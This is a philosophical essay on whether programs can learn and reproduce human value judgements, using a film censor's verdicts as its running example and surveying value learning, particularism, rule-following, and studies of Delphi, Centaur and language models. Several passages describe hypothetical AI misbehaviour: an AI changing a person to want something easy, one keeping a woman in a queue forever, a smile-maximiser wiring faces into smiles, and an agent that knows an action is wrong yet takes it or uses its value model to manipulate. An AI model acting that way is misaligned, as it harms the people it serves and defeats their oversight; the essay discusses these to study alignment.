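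In reinforcement learning, a reward is what an agent gets now, and the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. Sotala suggests that the brain stores these learned values partly as good or bad feelings attached to concepts. For example, someone who was attacked on a street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there again. On this account, human values are concepts that have become linked with reward and that we now care about for their own sake. An AI could learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to the person's concepts, and use the map to rank possible futures.

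Sotala's normative assumption is that liking matters more than wanting. The two depend on different processes in the brain, and researchers can suppress one without the other. He chooses liking because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. The assumption doesn't fit every case, since Stewart might have hated a film and still thought that people should be free to see it. Sotala also admits that the theory doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher aims, and that someone who thought through the same moral dilemmas in a different order might end up with different values. In that case, the brain would not determine a single set of values.

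A map of learned values can also record means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The paper proves that even slightly confusing means with ends can be disastrous in some situations.

We can put numbers into their main example. A woman loves a certain hour-long show, which is worth 20 points to her. She loses 1 point queueing for an hour before each show, then waits about 100 hours, worth nothing either way, before she can queue again. So she gains 19 points every 102 hours. An AI wrongly infers from her willingness to queue that an hour of queueing is worth *plus* 1 point to her. It calculates that her normal life is worth about 0.2 points an hour, while staying in the queue for ever is worth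 1. It therefore keeps her in the queue, where she really loses a point every hour.

Sotala distinguishes things we value for themselves from things that lose their appeal once they stop leading to a reward. We could test whether Alice values vegetables for themselves by convincing a copy of her brain that they are no healthier than ice cream and seeing which it chose. But the copy might keep eating vegetables out of habit, and we would need another assumption to tell a habit from a value.

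More recent proposals also look for values in brain activity. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests training AI on signals from the brain's valuation systems, partly because some of them are automatic and so offer "a degree of objectivity". This assumes that our automatic reactions are better evidence of our values than our considered opinions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes to infer the brain's reward functions and discard undesirable ones, such as those behind aggression. Somebody would have to decide which are undesirable, because a description of the reward functions doesn't include that decision.

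### Values as code

MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to write the whole extraction as a program. Its author introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, and published an outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The program needs an unlimited computer and a complete model of the causes and effects in a person's brain. It works in three stages:

1. Find the decision procedure that the brain is following. The procedure has to match the brain's activity step by step and compress it well. It should also make the person's beliefs coherent and their actions suitable for their goals.
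2. Find the person's standards for deciding what to value. Simulate many ways the person could develop, and give more weight to those that satisfy these standards without distorting the person's values.
3. Combine the results for different people using a formula.

The preference for rational-looking procedures in stage 1 is called "charity". It counts against the interpretation that Stewart always does the opposite of what he wants, but by itself it would favour the interpretation that he never makes a mistake. To find his mistakes, the program has to rely on the match with his brain's activity and on his own higher standards.

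One reader asked how the program could recognise a distortion, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." The author answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher standards. So the normative assumption is that these standards should override ordinary desires. That seems right for an addict who wants to stop wanting a drug, but less convincing for a man whose upbringing made him ashamed of enjoying anything erotic, because the shame may be the distortion.

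Nobody has run the program on a brain, and only about 42 per cent of its procedures had automated tests when the author introduced it. Writing it exposed a gap, as Pollock predicted such exercises would. A reader noticed that ranking outcomes from best to worst doesn't show whether someone would prefer a middling outcome to a coin toss between the best and the worst, and the author agreed to change that part.

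### Predicting a verdict and correcting it

We can predict Stewart's verdicts without any of these assumptions, because all five pairs in the table ban and allow the same films, whether he gets what he wants, works against it or wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore no objection to step 5 of the argument from computability, that some program gives the same verdicts as he would. Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where the purpose of working out people's preferences is to satisfy them, not to predict what they will do.

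We do need the assumptions if we want to correct a verdict. Suppose a copy of Stewart bans a film late at night and allows it the next morning. The ban was a mistake if tiredness made him careless, but allowing the film was the mistake if tiredness wore down his detachment as a lawyer and let him see how degrading it was. His policy includes both verdicts, with nothing to show which one is mistaken. Christiano's definition of values avoids this problem by leaving any corrections to the simulated person, who may repeat the mistake.

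Extending someone's values to a new situation can raise the same problem. Sotala's example is the old American rule that a landowner owned everything above the land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The old rule, taken literally, favoured the landowners. We need to know which parts of the old rule mattered to people before we can say that the new one was faithful to what they had valued about owning land. A simulation of the judges would predict their ruling without showing whether they had extended the rule correctly.

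An AI that corrects people could also end up controlling them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if an AI sees even a small chance that a changed person's new goals are their real ones, it may expect to do better by changing the person to want something easy. Whether this counts as harm depends on the same choice as in the button example. If H's goal is R(0), H loses on every turn it spends pressing B(1), but if its goal is R(2), pressing X can never harm it.

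## Can evaluative distinctions be stated in non-evaluative terms?

The puzzle about pornography and erotic art was to find a rule that a scriptwriter could use. Such a rule has to describe films in terms that the scriptwriter can apply without sharing the censor's sense of what is obscene. "No nude scene longer than ten seconds" would qualify, but "nothing degrading" would not. Some philosophers doubt that any such rule could match people's verdicts about obscenity or anything else we evaluate.

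### Nothing in common

The philosopher John McDowell raised this doubt in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). He accepted that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If the opera is acceptable and the sex film isn't, they must differ in content, setting or audience. But it doesn't follow that all obscene films share a feature we could describe without using "obscene" or a word like it. Someone who didn't already understand the word might look at a list of a thousand obscene films, see no reason to group them together, and have no idea how to classify the next one. Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if the things it applies to have no such feature in common.

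Cruelty is a common example. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes the philosopher Margaret Little, who observes that it may be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt, or forget to invite someone to a party, whereas causing pain with a spinal tap is not cruel. Simon Kirchin gives the example of a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing it might be kinder after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin thinks such complications could go on for ever.

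McDowell argued against philosophers who divide a word like "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude of disapproval. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, their view implies that people could master the descriptive part without evaluating anything. An outsider who disapproved of nothing could then learn to apply the word exactly as we do. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, finds this implausible and suggests that the outsider would fail because there is no neutral pattern to find.

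A program that learns from examples looks a lot like this outsider, so shapelessness seems to threaten step 6 of the argument from computability, the claim that we can reproduce human value judgements in software. But nobody has proved that evaluative concepts are shapeless. Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature, and McDowell claimed only that it was possible. Väyrynen also points out that "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define in other terms. If that makes them shapeless too, shapelessness can't prevent a program from learning a concept, because programs can already recognise horses in photographs.

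### Reasons that change sides

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny that moral judgement depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* bases this view on the claim that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and a reason against it in another. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but may be a reason to do it as a protest against a bad law. Being considerate is usually good, but not when it means wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow. Nudity may count against a sex film and in favour of an opera.

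We could try to save a principle by adding exceptions. "Keep your promises" becomes "keep your promises unless you promised something immoral", then "or unless someone forced you to promise", with no obvious place to stop. According to particularists, an experienced judge knows the range of differences that cruelty can make, rather than a list of exceptions, much as an English speaker knows the many uses of "and". She can use past cases to see what to look for in a new one, but they don't determine the answer.

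However, a rule can determine whether a reason counts for or against an action in a given case. The tiny network described earlier outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Switching on the first input raises the output if the second is off and lowers it if the second is on. Neither input always counts in the same direction, yet the rule can be stated in one line. Defenders of moral principles make much the same objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016).

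To rule out a program, particularists need the stronger claim that no finite rule leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Selim Berker argues that they must accept this claim, and that it leaves them unable to explain what a reason is. If brains are computable, the claim is false of the verdicts people give, because a program that simulates a brain is a finite string of symbols. It could still be true of the *correct* verdicts, if those differ from what people would say.

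### The pattern reply

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argue that we could do this only if the examples shared a non-moral pattern, however complicated, that we could pick up. Otherwise it would be incredible that we apply a word like "right" so consistently.

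They also observe how much our verdicts depend on ordinary facts. We may think an action wrong because it breaks a promise, change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

The pattern doesn't have to be a single shared feature. Suppose a censor bans any film with at least two of three features: close-ups of genitals, no plot, and an advertisement that promises sex. One banned film may have only the first two, another only the last two, and a third only the first and last. None of the three features is common to all these films, but one short rule covers them.

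In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) defends the particularists with several replies. One comes from Jay Garfield, who argued that people can learn only patterns that are fairly short and clear. If the pattern behind "game" or "wrong" were short and clear, somebody should have stated it by now. Another reply uses the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. This suggests that they compare animals with typical birds rather than look for a feature that all birds share.

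Neither reply shows that a program couldn't learn the concept. A program can store descriptions of some typical birds and measure how closely a new animal resembles them, which is a finite procedure even if no feature is common to all birds. Garfield's reply has also become weaker since 2000. Image-recognition networks learn from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, and nobody can turn those numbers into a short, clear rule. Children learn the grammar of their first language long before they can state any of it.

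Tsu's most interesting reply is based on McDowell, who thought that what unites the things we call cruel may lie in us. People who share a way of life find the same things funny, outrageous or forgivable, and apply words accordingly. In Tsu's example, a Chinese observer sees filial piety in an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch the dance many times without understanding why it is pious.

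McDowell may well be right about this, but the foreigner could still learn the concept by studying the locals as well as the dance, and finding out what they notice and care about. A program could do the same if its examples included enough information about people.

### A pattern that nobody can state

Byers and Schleifer, in *Mathematics, Morality & Machines*, argue that moral machines are impossible because judgement doesn't follow rules. Everyone in a classroom may agree that cruelty is wrong, but it is harder to decide whether a particular punishment was cruel, and Byers and Schleifer think no algorithm can do that. They also predicted in 2010 that programmers would never get computers to match our command of language, a prediction that now looks wrong.

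Nobody has a rule book for cruelty, but a computer doesn't need one. An adding machine adds numbers by following rules that are only about ones and zeros. Similarly, a trained classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort things such as films into categories, follows exact rules for multiplying and adding, none of which is about films.

Shapelessness is therefore a serious objection to written rules, including the one needed to solve the puzzle, but a much weaker objection to classifiers. Both sides in the debate about particularism generally agree that a complete table of cases and verdicts wouldn't count as a moral principle, since it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. But it would still identify the right films to ban. A scriptwriter could even manage without a rule by running each draft through a classifier and seeing which changes altered the verdict.

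McDowell could accept most of this. *Virtue and Reason* (1979) describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which sounds more like a good classifier than a book of rules. But McDowell adds that a kind person acts from an awareness of what the situation requires, not from blind habit. This difference could affect the verdicts, because a classifier might rely on something that merely tends to accompany obscenity, such as cheap lighting, and then allow an obscene film with better lighting. Someone who knows why people object to obscene films is less likely to make that mistake.

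A program might learn this too, from enough books and conversations. It would then be much less of an outsider, so its success wouldn't show that obscenity has a neutral description. The same is true of an emulation of Justice Stewart. We could write the whole program in ones and zeros, but it would work by reproducing his outlook.

### Going on in the same way

McDowell took part of his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to continue a number series. In Seo and Thorson's version, from *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, a child sees the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and correctly continues it to 20. When her teacher asks her to start from 1000, she writes 1000, 1004, 1008. She insists that she is doing the same as before, because her rule was to add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. Nothing in her earlier answers shows that she is wrong about her rule.

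In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned this into a problem about everybody. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Your past answers fit both operations. The sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant plus, and that you should now say 125.

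Kripke argues that how you are disposed to answer an addition problem doesn't settle how you should answer it. A simulation of your brain would confirm that you were always disposed to say 125 when asked for 68 + 57. But your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die. They also include mistakes. If you regularly forget to carry a digit when you add long columns, and "plus" means whatever operation matches your dispositions, then your wrong answers count as correct by definition.

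Writing the rule as a computer program doesn't solve the problem. Seo and Thorson consider someone who declares that the right answers are whatever the computer produces. But the code may contain errors and the computer may break down, and we can't identify a breakdown without already knowing what the computer was supposed to do. Yudkowsky's view of morality as a fixed computation faces a similar difficulty, because it depends on there being a fact about which computation a person's brain is supposed to carry out.

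Suppose a simulated Stewart bans a film because he misheard a line of dialogue. The simulation correctly predicts Stewart's verdict, but Stewart himself would call that verdict a mistake if he heard the line again. We could define the correct verdict as the one he would give when rested, attentive and well informed. This rules out the verdict based on the misheard line, but somebody has to choose the conditions. If we choose them by asking when he gives the right verdicts, we have assumed what we were trying to define.

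We can check a person's sums by another method, but nobody has an independent method for checking verdicts about obscenity. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards shows that we can't separate Stewart's values from his errors using his behaviour alone. A classifier trained on his verdicts can sometimes improve on them. If his slips are random, a classifier that fits his overall pattern may correct a few of them. But if he always misjudges films in foreign languages, it will learn to misjudge them too.

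Kripke's problem applies to all meaning, so it isn't a special weakness of machines or of value judgements, and teachers still teach addition despite it. But it shows that anyone who attempts step 6 has to choose between copying the verdicts people give and producing the verdicts they ought to give.

### Whose corrections count?

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein looked beyond the individual for a solution. We say the child has made a mistake because she has departed from what the rest of us do. Seo and Thorson take a similar view. A newcomer to basketball learns to shoot a free throw partly because other players correct her. They add that with ethical rules there may be no agreed community to do the correcting. The religious traditionalist and the radical feminist could each find plenty of people to confirm their verdicts on films.

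A community can agree on a value judgement and still be wrong. In *On computable numbers with an application to the Alan Turing problem*, Huws and Finnis (2017) discuss the law under which an English court convicted Turing in 1952. The court had to find that a man had committed an act of "gross indecency" with another man. Checking that both people were men required no value judgement, but calling the act grossly indecent did. Many people in Britain would have agreed with that judgement at the time. The Queen pardoned Turing in 2013, and most people in Britain would now say that a program that accurately reproduced the verdicts of 1952 would have been wrong about him.

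Huws and Finnis conclude that the law isn't computable, because verdicts depend on politics, social attitudes and personal circumstances, and a Turing machine's tape would have to contain the whole of society. This is a good argument that nobody can predict verdicts from the statute alone, but it doesn't show that the law isn't computable, because a computable function can have an enormous input.

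When judges disagree, we might let them vote, but we would still have to decide what they vote on. Suppose three judges use a simplified version of the *Miller* test, under which a film is obscene if it is patently offensive and lacks serious value.

| Judge | Patently offensive? | Lacks serious value? | Obscene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
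| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the judges vote on each condition separately, a majority finds that the film meets both, and they ban it. If they vote on the final verdict, they allow it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Each judge is consistent, and a program could easily follow either procedure, but we couldn't learn which procedure was right from accurate simulations of all three judges' verdicts.

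### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses computability theory to argue that machines that learn moral principles from examples cannot be moral agents. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation and in the time available, and Passamonti thinks the halting problem prevents anyone from guaranteeing that a machine will do this.

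The argument's example is a military drone with three learned commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. The drone is about to bomb an airbase when a group of civilians gathers near the target, apparently as human shields. It has to work out whether to abort. If the calculation never ends, the drone will carry out the strike without having decided to. Passamonti argues that we could not prevent this with a "Moral Checking Machine" that determines in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, because such a machine would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

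The halting problem rules out only a single program that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. We can still prove that many particular programs will. The adding machine, for example, halts whenever its tape contains two numbers in the right form. A standard image classifier does a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each picture and then stops, although Passamonti says that the argument covers every machine that learns from data, including neural networks.

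The time limit makes the problem easier. We can find out whether a program will halt within a million steps by running it for that many, even though we can't always find out whether it will *ever* halt. The drone's designers could therefore make it abort if it hasn't reached a decision after two seconds. The drone would then always make a choice, though aborting might sometimes be the wrong one. The drone in the example is dangerous because its designers made "strike" the default.

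Some moral questions can't be answered by any general method. One example is which buttons are safe to press in an endless row, where each button starts a different program and releases a poison if that program ever halts. A method that always gave the right answer would solve the halting problem. But we might be able to prove that the program behind a particular button runs for ever, and we could find out whether any given program halts within its first million steps. A film censor's work is more like these two cases, because each ruling is about one film and has a deadline.

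A more realistic difficulty in Passamonti's account is that the machine has to check each new action against all its earlier commitments. If this depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, a simple method may have to search about a billion combinations. With 300 facts, the search would eventually end, but far too late to guide the action. People can't do such a search either. They look for the most obvious conflicts and then act, and a program can do the same.

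Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to continue the strike. This is doubtful, because people sometimes freeze in an emergency. The halting problem also applies to people, since no general method can tell in every case whether someone with endless time and paper will make up their mind. In practice, a human operator has a deadline. If an operator who continues the strike while still in doubt counts as having made a decision, so should a drone that aborts when its two seconds run out.

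## How well do existing programs reproduce human value judgements?

Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine could learn a human value from examples. In 2001 Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as a basic motive, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might count smiley faces as smiles and, if it became powerful enough, fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

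In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this was absurd, because a machine clever enough to control the galaxy would have to be too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He predicted that by the time anyone could build such a machine, programs would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do. He had also dropped the idea of fixing the recogniser in advance and now wanted it to keep learning.

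Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that telling two pictures apart is different from putting them in the right categories. Any computer can tell a smiley face from a photograph of a smile, because the two files contain different digits. Whether the two pictures belong in the same category depends on what we want the category for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though her smile is made of paint.

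Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army, which he admits may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs to detect camouflaged tanks, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had all come from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky thought that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if trained on the same photographs.

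*Magical Categories* adds that new situations raise questions that old examples don't cover. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody there was on life support, so the considerations that matter in such a case would not have affected how anyone sorted the pictures. Yudkowsky concluded that the real problem was "one of communication", because no set of training examples can fully show the boundaries of a category like "good".

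### Did language models prove him wrong?

When asked about the original example, whether molecular smiley faces would be a good substitute for happy people, language models answer no. Some LessWrong readers take this as evidence that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about learning from examples. Others reply that he was talking about what a powerful machine would try to bring about, which we can't discover by asking it a question.

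Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes a more careful case against Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts that they never expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. But he thinks they did expect it to be hard to produce a function that programmers could consult and that would rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. In his view, GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, came close to such a function. People could describe an outcome to it and usually get a sensible opinion about whether it was good.

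Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting it to *want* those things, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because a complicated goal is more difficult to instil than a simple one. Barnett's critics also doubted that a program we can consult is much of an advance. One pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another commenter thought this was a bad comparison because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and knows little about its situation, whereas a language model could be part of the machine.

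The 2008 essay gives some support to both sides. The word "communication" suggests that the problem is getting the machine to learn the category. But the essay also describes a machine that has learned exactly which expressions Hibbard would call smiles and, once it is powerful enough, wires people's faces into permanent smiles. A more accurate classifier would not prevent that, because the mistake was to make smiles the goal.

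Hibbard was therefore largely right about how well programs would recognise human categories, and Yudkowsky was right that good recognition doesn't give a machine a safe goal. But Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated how much programs would learn about human values while still far from superintelligent. One of his colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected programs to be so good at language so early. Step 6 of the argument from computability is about reproducing people's judgements in software, which mostly requires recognition.

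### A program trained on 1.7 million verdicts

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tried to teach a program moral judgement almost entirely by example. They began with a language model trained on a large amount of text, with extra training in common sense. Judging whether it is all right to let a child poke a coin into a socket, for example, requires knowing that sockets are dangerous. They then trained the model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans who do small online tasks for pay.

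The resulting program, Delphi, takes a short description and returns a phrase such as "it's rude". Without having been given a rule about bears, it classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Moral particularists use cases like these to argue that no simple rule is adequate.

Delphi's answers matched people's judgements 92.8 per cent of the time when researchers tested it on 1,000 situations excluded from its training. GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent and the older GPT-3 only 60.2 per cent. The comparison slightly favours Delphi, because it was trained on judgements from the same source. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent when it was given 30 examples, which suggests that some of its errors arose because it had not been shown what sort of answer the researchers wanted. Language models have also improved a great deal since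 GPT-4.

Delphi needed surprisingly few examples. Trained on fewer than 2,000 judgements, a thousandth of the full set, it reached 86.9 per cent accuracy, and the full set added about six percentage points. A training set that included more complicated situations, such as "speaking loudly in a library", gave better results than one seven times larger that contained only simple ones, such as "speaking".

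Delphi apparently got much of the inductive bias it needed from ordinary human writing. Its makers built it from people's writing and judgements, without modelling anyone's brain or having to define "wrong".

### How high could the score go?

A program's agreement with people has a ceiling because people disagree with one another. Suppose that nine in ten viewers agree on whether to ban or allow each film, and that chance determines who dissents. Two randomly chosen viewers will then agree about 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A program that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a randomly chosen viewer 90 per cent of the time, and can't do better without information about that particular viewer.

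A program that tends to give popular answers can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it knows no more about morality and reasons no better than they do. This may explain one result in Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. In the first of two studies, 501 people rated moral judgements and explanations by a GPT model and by other people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters agreed with the model more often than with the people.

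The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about Delphi's 92.8 per cent. Nearly everyone agrees that helping a friend is good and that helping a friend spread fake news is bad. A program could score highly on a test full of such cases and still do badly on the ones that a film board argues about. To find out whether the program matched Justice Stewart, we would need to test it on borderline films and know how often Stewart gave the same verdict on a second viewing.

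### Better advice than an ethicist's?

The second study by Dillion and colleagues used harder cases. They took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*, and asked GPT-4o for advice on each. Nine hundred people then rated the model's advice and Appiah's. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

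This measures what readers liked, but not whether the advice was right or how often the model reached the same verdict as Appiah. We would need to know how often they agreed to tell whether a program reproduced his judgements. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be sceptical of such studies because the questions in the column are so difficult.

The writing style may also have influenced readers. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared GPT-4's answers to moral questions with university students' answers, without knowing which were which, and preferred GPT-4's. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to the model's writing style. The comparison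 was also not very demanding, because the human answers came from undergraduates responding to a researcher's questions.

Knowing who wrote the advice also makes some difference. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), people preferred the AI's advice in 53.7 per cent of dilemmas when they didn't know the source, and in 47 per cent when they knew.

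### Rewordings, odd cases and other countries

If a program has learned a value, its judgements should not depend on details that people would ignore. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that language models often fail this test. Relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change which one a model preferred. They conclude that earlier findings about the morality of language models don't hold up, because the way researchers presented the options distorted the answers.

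PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a similar problem. People are somewhat biased towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas, and the models were more so. The models also favoured either "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, which people don't do. A model that favours "no" might advise against cutting a scene when asked "Should I cut it?" and against keeping it when asked "Should I keep it?" One of the researchers, Maier, warned people not to rely uncritically on the models' advice just because it sounds compelling.

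*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) also found exaggerated preferences. The original Moral Machine was a website where people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The study scores each preference by how much a characteristic raises someone's chance of being spared. People's preference for law-abiding pedestrians over lawbreakers scored 0.4, which means they spared the law-abiding in roughly 70 per cent of choices. Most models in the GPT-4o family scored 0.8, or roughly 90 per cent.

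A program that always gave the majority's answer would exaggerate in this way, since it would turn a 70 per cent preference into a 100 per cent one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same models gave less weight than people did to saving the young (0.2 against 0.5). Their choices also strongly favoured pedestrians over passengers, whereas people's favoured them only slightly. A film board that used such a program might get the popular verdict on most films and still give some considerations far too much weight.

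Updating a program can also change its verdicts. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas shifted between two versions towards sacrificing one person to save several. The paper raises the concern that a popular chatbot could pass such a shift on to its users. A court that had adopted the earlier version as its standard of obscenity would have to decide whether the new version had corrected the standard or replaced it.

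Delphi's worst mistakes were on questions that people hardly ever ask, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which almost anyone would condemn at once. It also did poorly on some foreign customs, as we would expect from a program that learned from Americans. It correctly classed kissing someone on the cheek in greeting as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

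Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of them, and about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the answers contradicted only 0.2 per cent. Some of the answers that looked prejudiced may therefore have described how the world is, since many poor people do not enjoy their rights.

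Extra training on questions that Delphi had got wrong reduced the 1.3 per cent to 0.7. But the researchers had to choose which answers to correct, and they did so by assuming that everybody has all of these rights. They compare this to a change of mind by the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed finding moral principles by looking for patterns in many people's judgements, but he later argued that principles of justice must sometimes overrule those judgements.

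Other programs reproduce human failings just as faithfully. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that language models share people's tendency to blame driverless cars too readily. *A moral Turing test* (2026) shows that even the old GPT-3.5 models reproduced the well-known human tendency to accept sacrificing one person to save others more readily if nobody has to push the victim by hand. Whether these results count as successes depends on whether we want programs to give the verdicts people give or the ones people ought to give.

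### Predicting what people choose

Many of these tests compare a program with the average person. Predicting what a particular person will do next is harder. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a program called Centaur to do this across experimental psychology. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including all of the more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 participants. They then further trained Llama, a language model from Meta, on this text for five days.

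To test Centaur, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants from its training and used it to predict each of their choices from what the person had done so far. Its average score was equivalent to giving a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the person made. The equivalent figure was about 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, and about 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Where the researchers had a specialised model for comparison, Centaur beat it in all but one experiment.

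Most of the experiments Centaur was trained on were about topics like gambling and memory. But it also predicted people's choices well in a study of moral decisions, a kind of experiment not in its training data. This is some evidence that a program can apply what it learns about people in one area to another, as it would have to do to handle a new kind of film.

Several psychologists doubt that Centaur works anything like a mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that it behaves very differently from a person after simple changes to an experiment. According to Science (2025), critics found that it could recall far more digits than anyone can and respond with superhuman speed. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argue that it could learn to imitate almost any regular pattern, including ones no human mind could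 produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also argues that Centaur produces humanlike outputs through processes unlike those of people.

How a program reaches its answers matters a great deal if the aim is to explain the mind, and less if the aim is only to reproduce verdicts. But a program that gets the right answers in a peculiar way may go wrong when the situation changes, and there is evidence that Centaur does.

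Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order to press the J key every time. A person who read this would press J, but Centaur mostly didn't follow the order and still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. On two of the tasks it beat those models even when its only input was the list of keys people had pressed. People's choices contain patterns, such as a habit of repeating or switching, that a program can use to predict them without understanding the task. Centaur did better with the correct instructions, so it did use them to some extent.

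A program trained on a censor's rulings could take similar shortcuts. If the censor tended to ban films in batches, the program might learn to predict a ban whenever the previous film was banned. It would score well on old records but be useless to a scriptwriter. We could detect this by changing something that ought to matter, such as moving the opera to the seedy cinema, and checking whether the program responded as the censor would.

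Orr and colleagues also object that the original participants often looked at pictures or responded to timed signals, while Centaur received a written description of the experiment. Nobody had tested whether people would make the same choices when given the written version. Likewise, people may judge a film quite differently after reading a paragraph about it than after watching it.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

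A program that does a film censor's job only has to give the right verdicts. Many programs now also act, for instance by writing software or sending messages on someone's behalf. Such a program could correctly say that an action is wrong when asked, and still take that action.

This was the main point of Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett. A machine needs a good model of people's values both to help them and to manipulate them, so a good model is no evidence of good intentions. Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. The question is reasonable, since a model's training affects both what it says about values and how it behaves. A third participant thought that current models do care about our preferences to some extent, and that the difficulty is to keep them caring when they are much more powerful or when users try to trick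 them.

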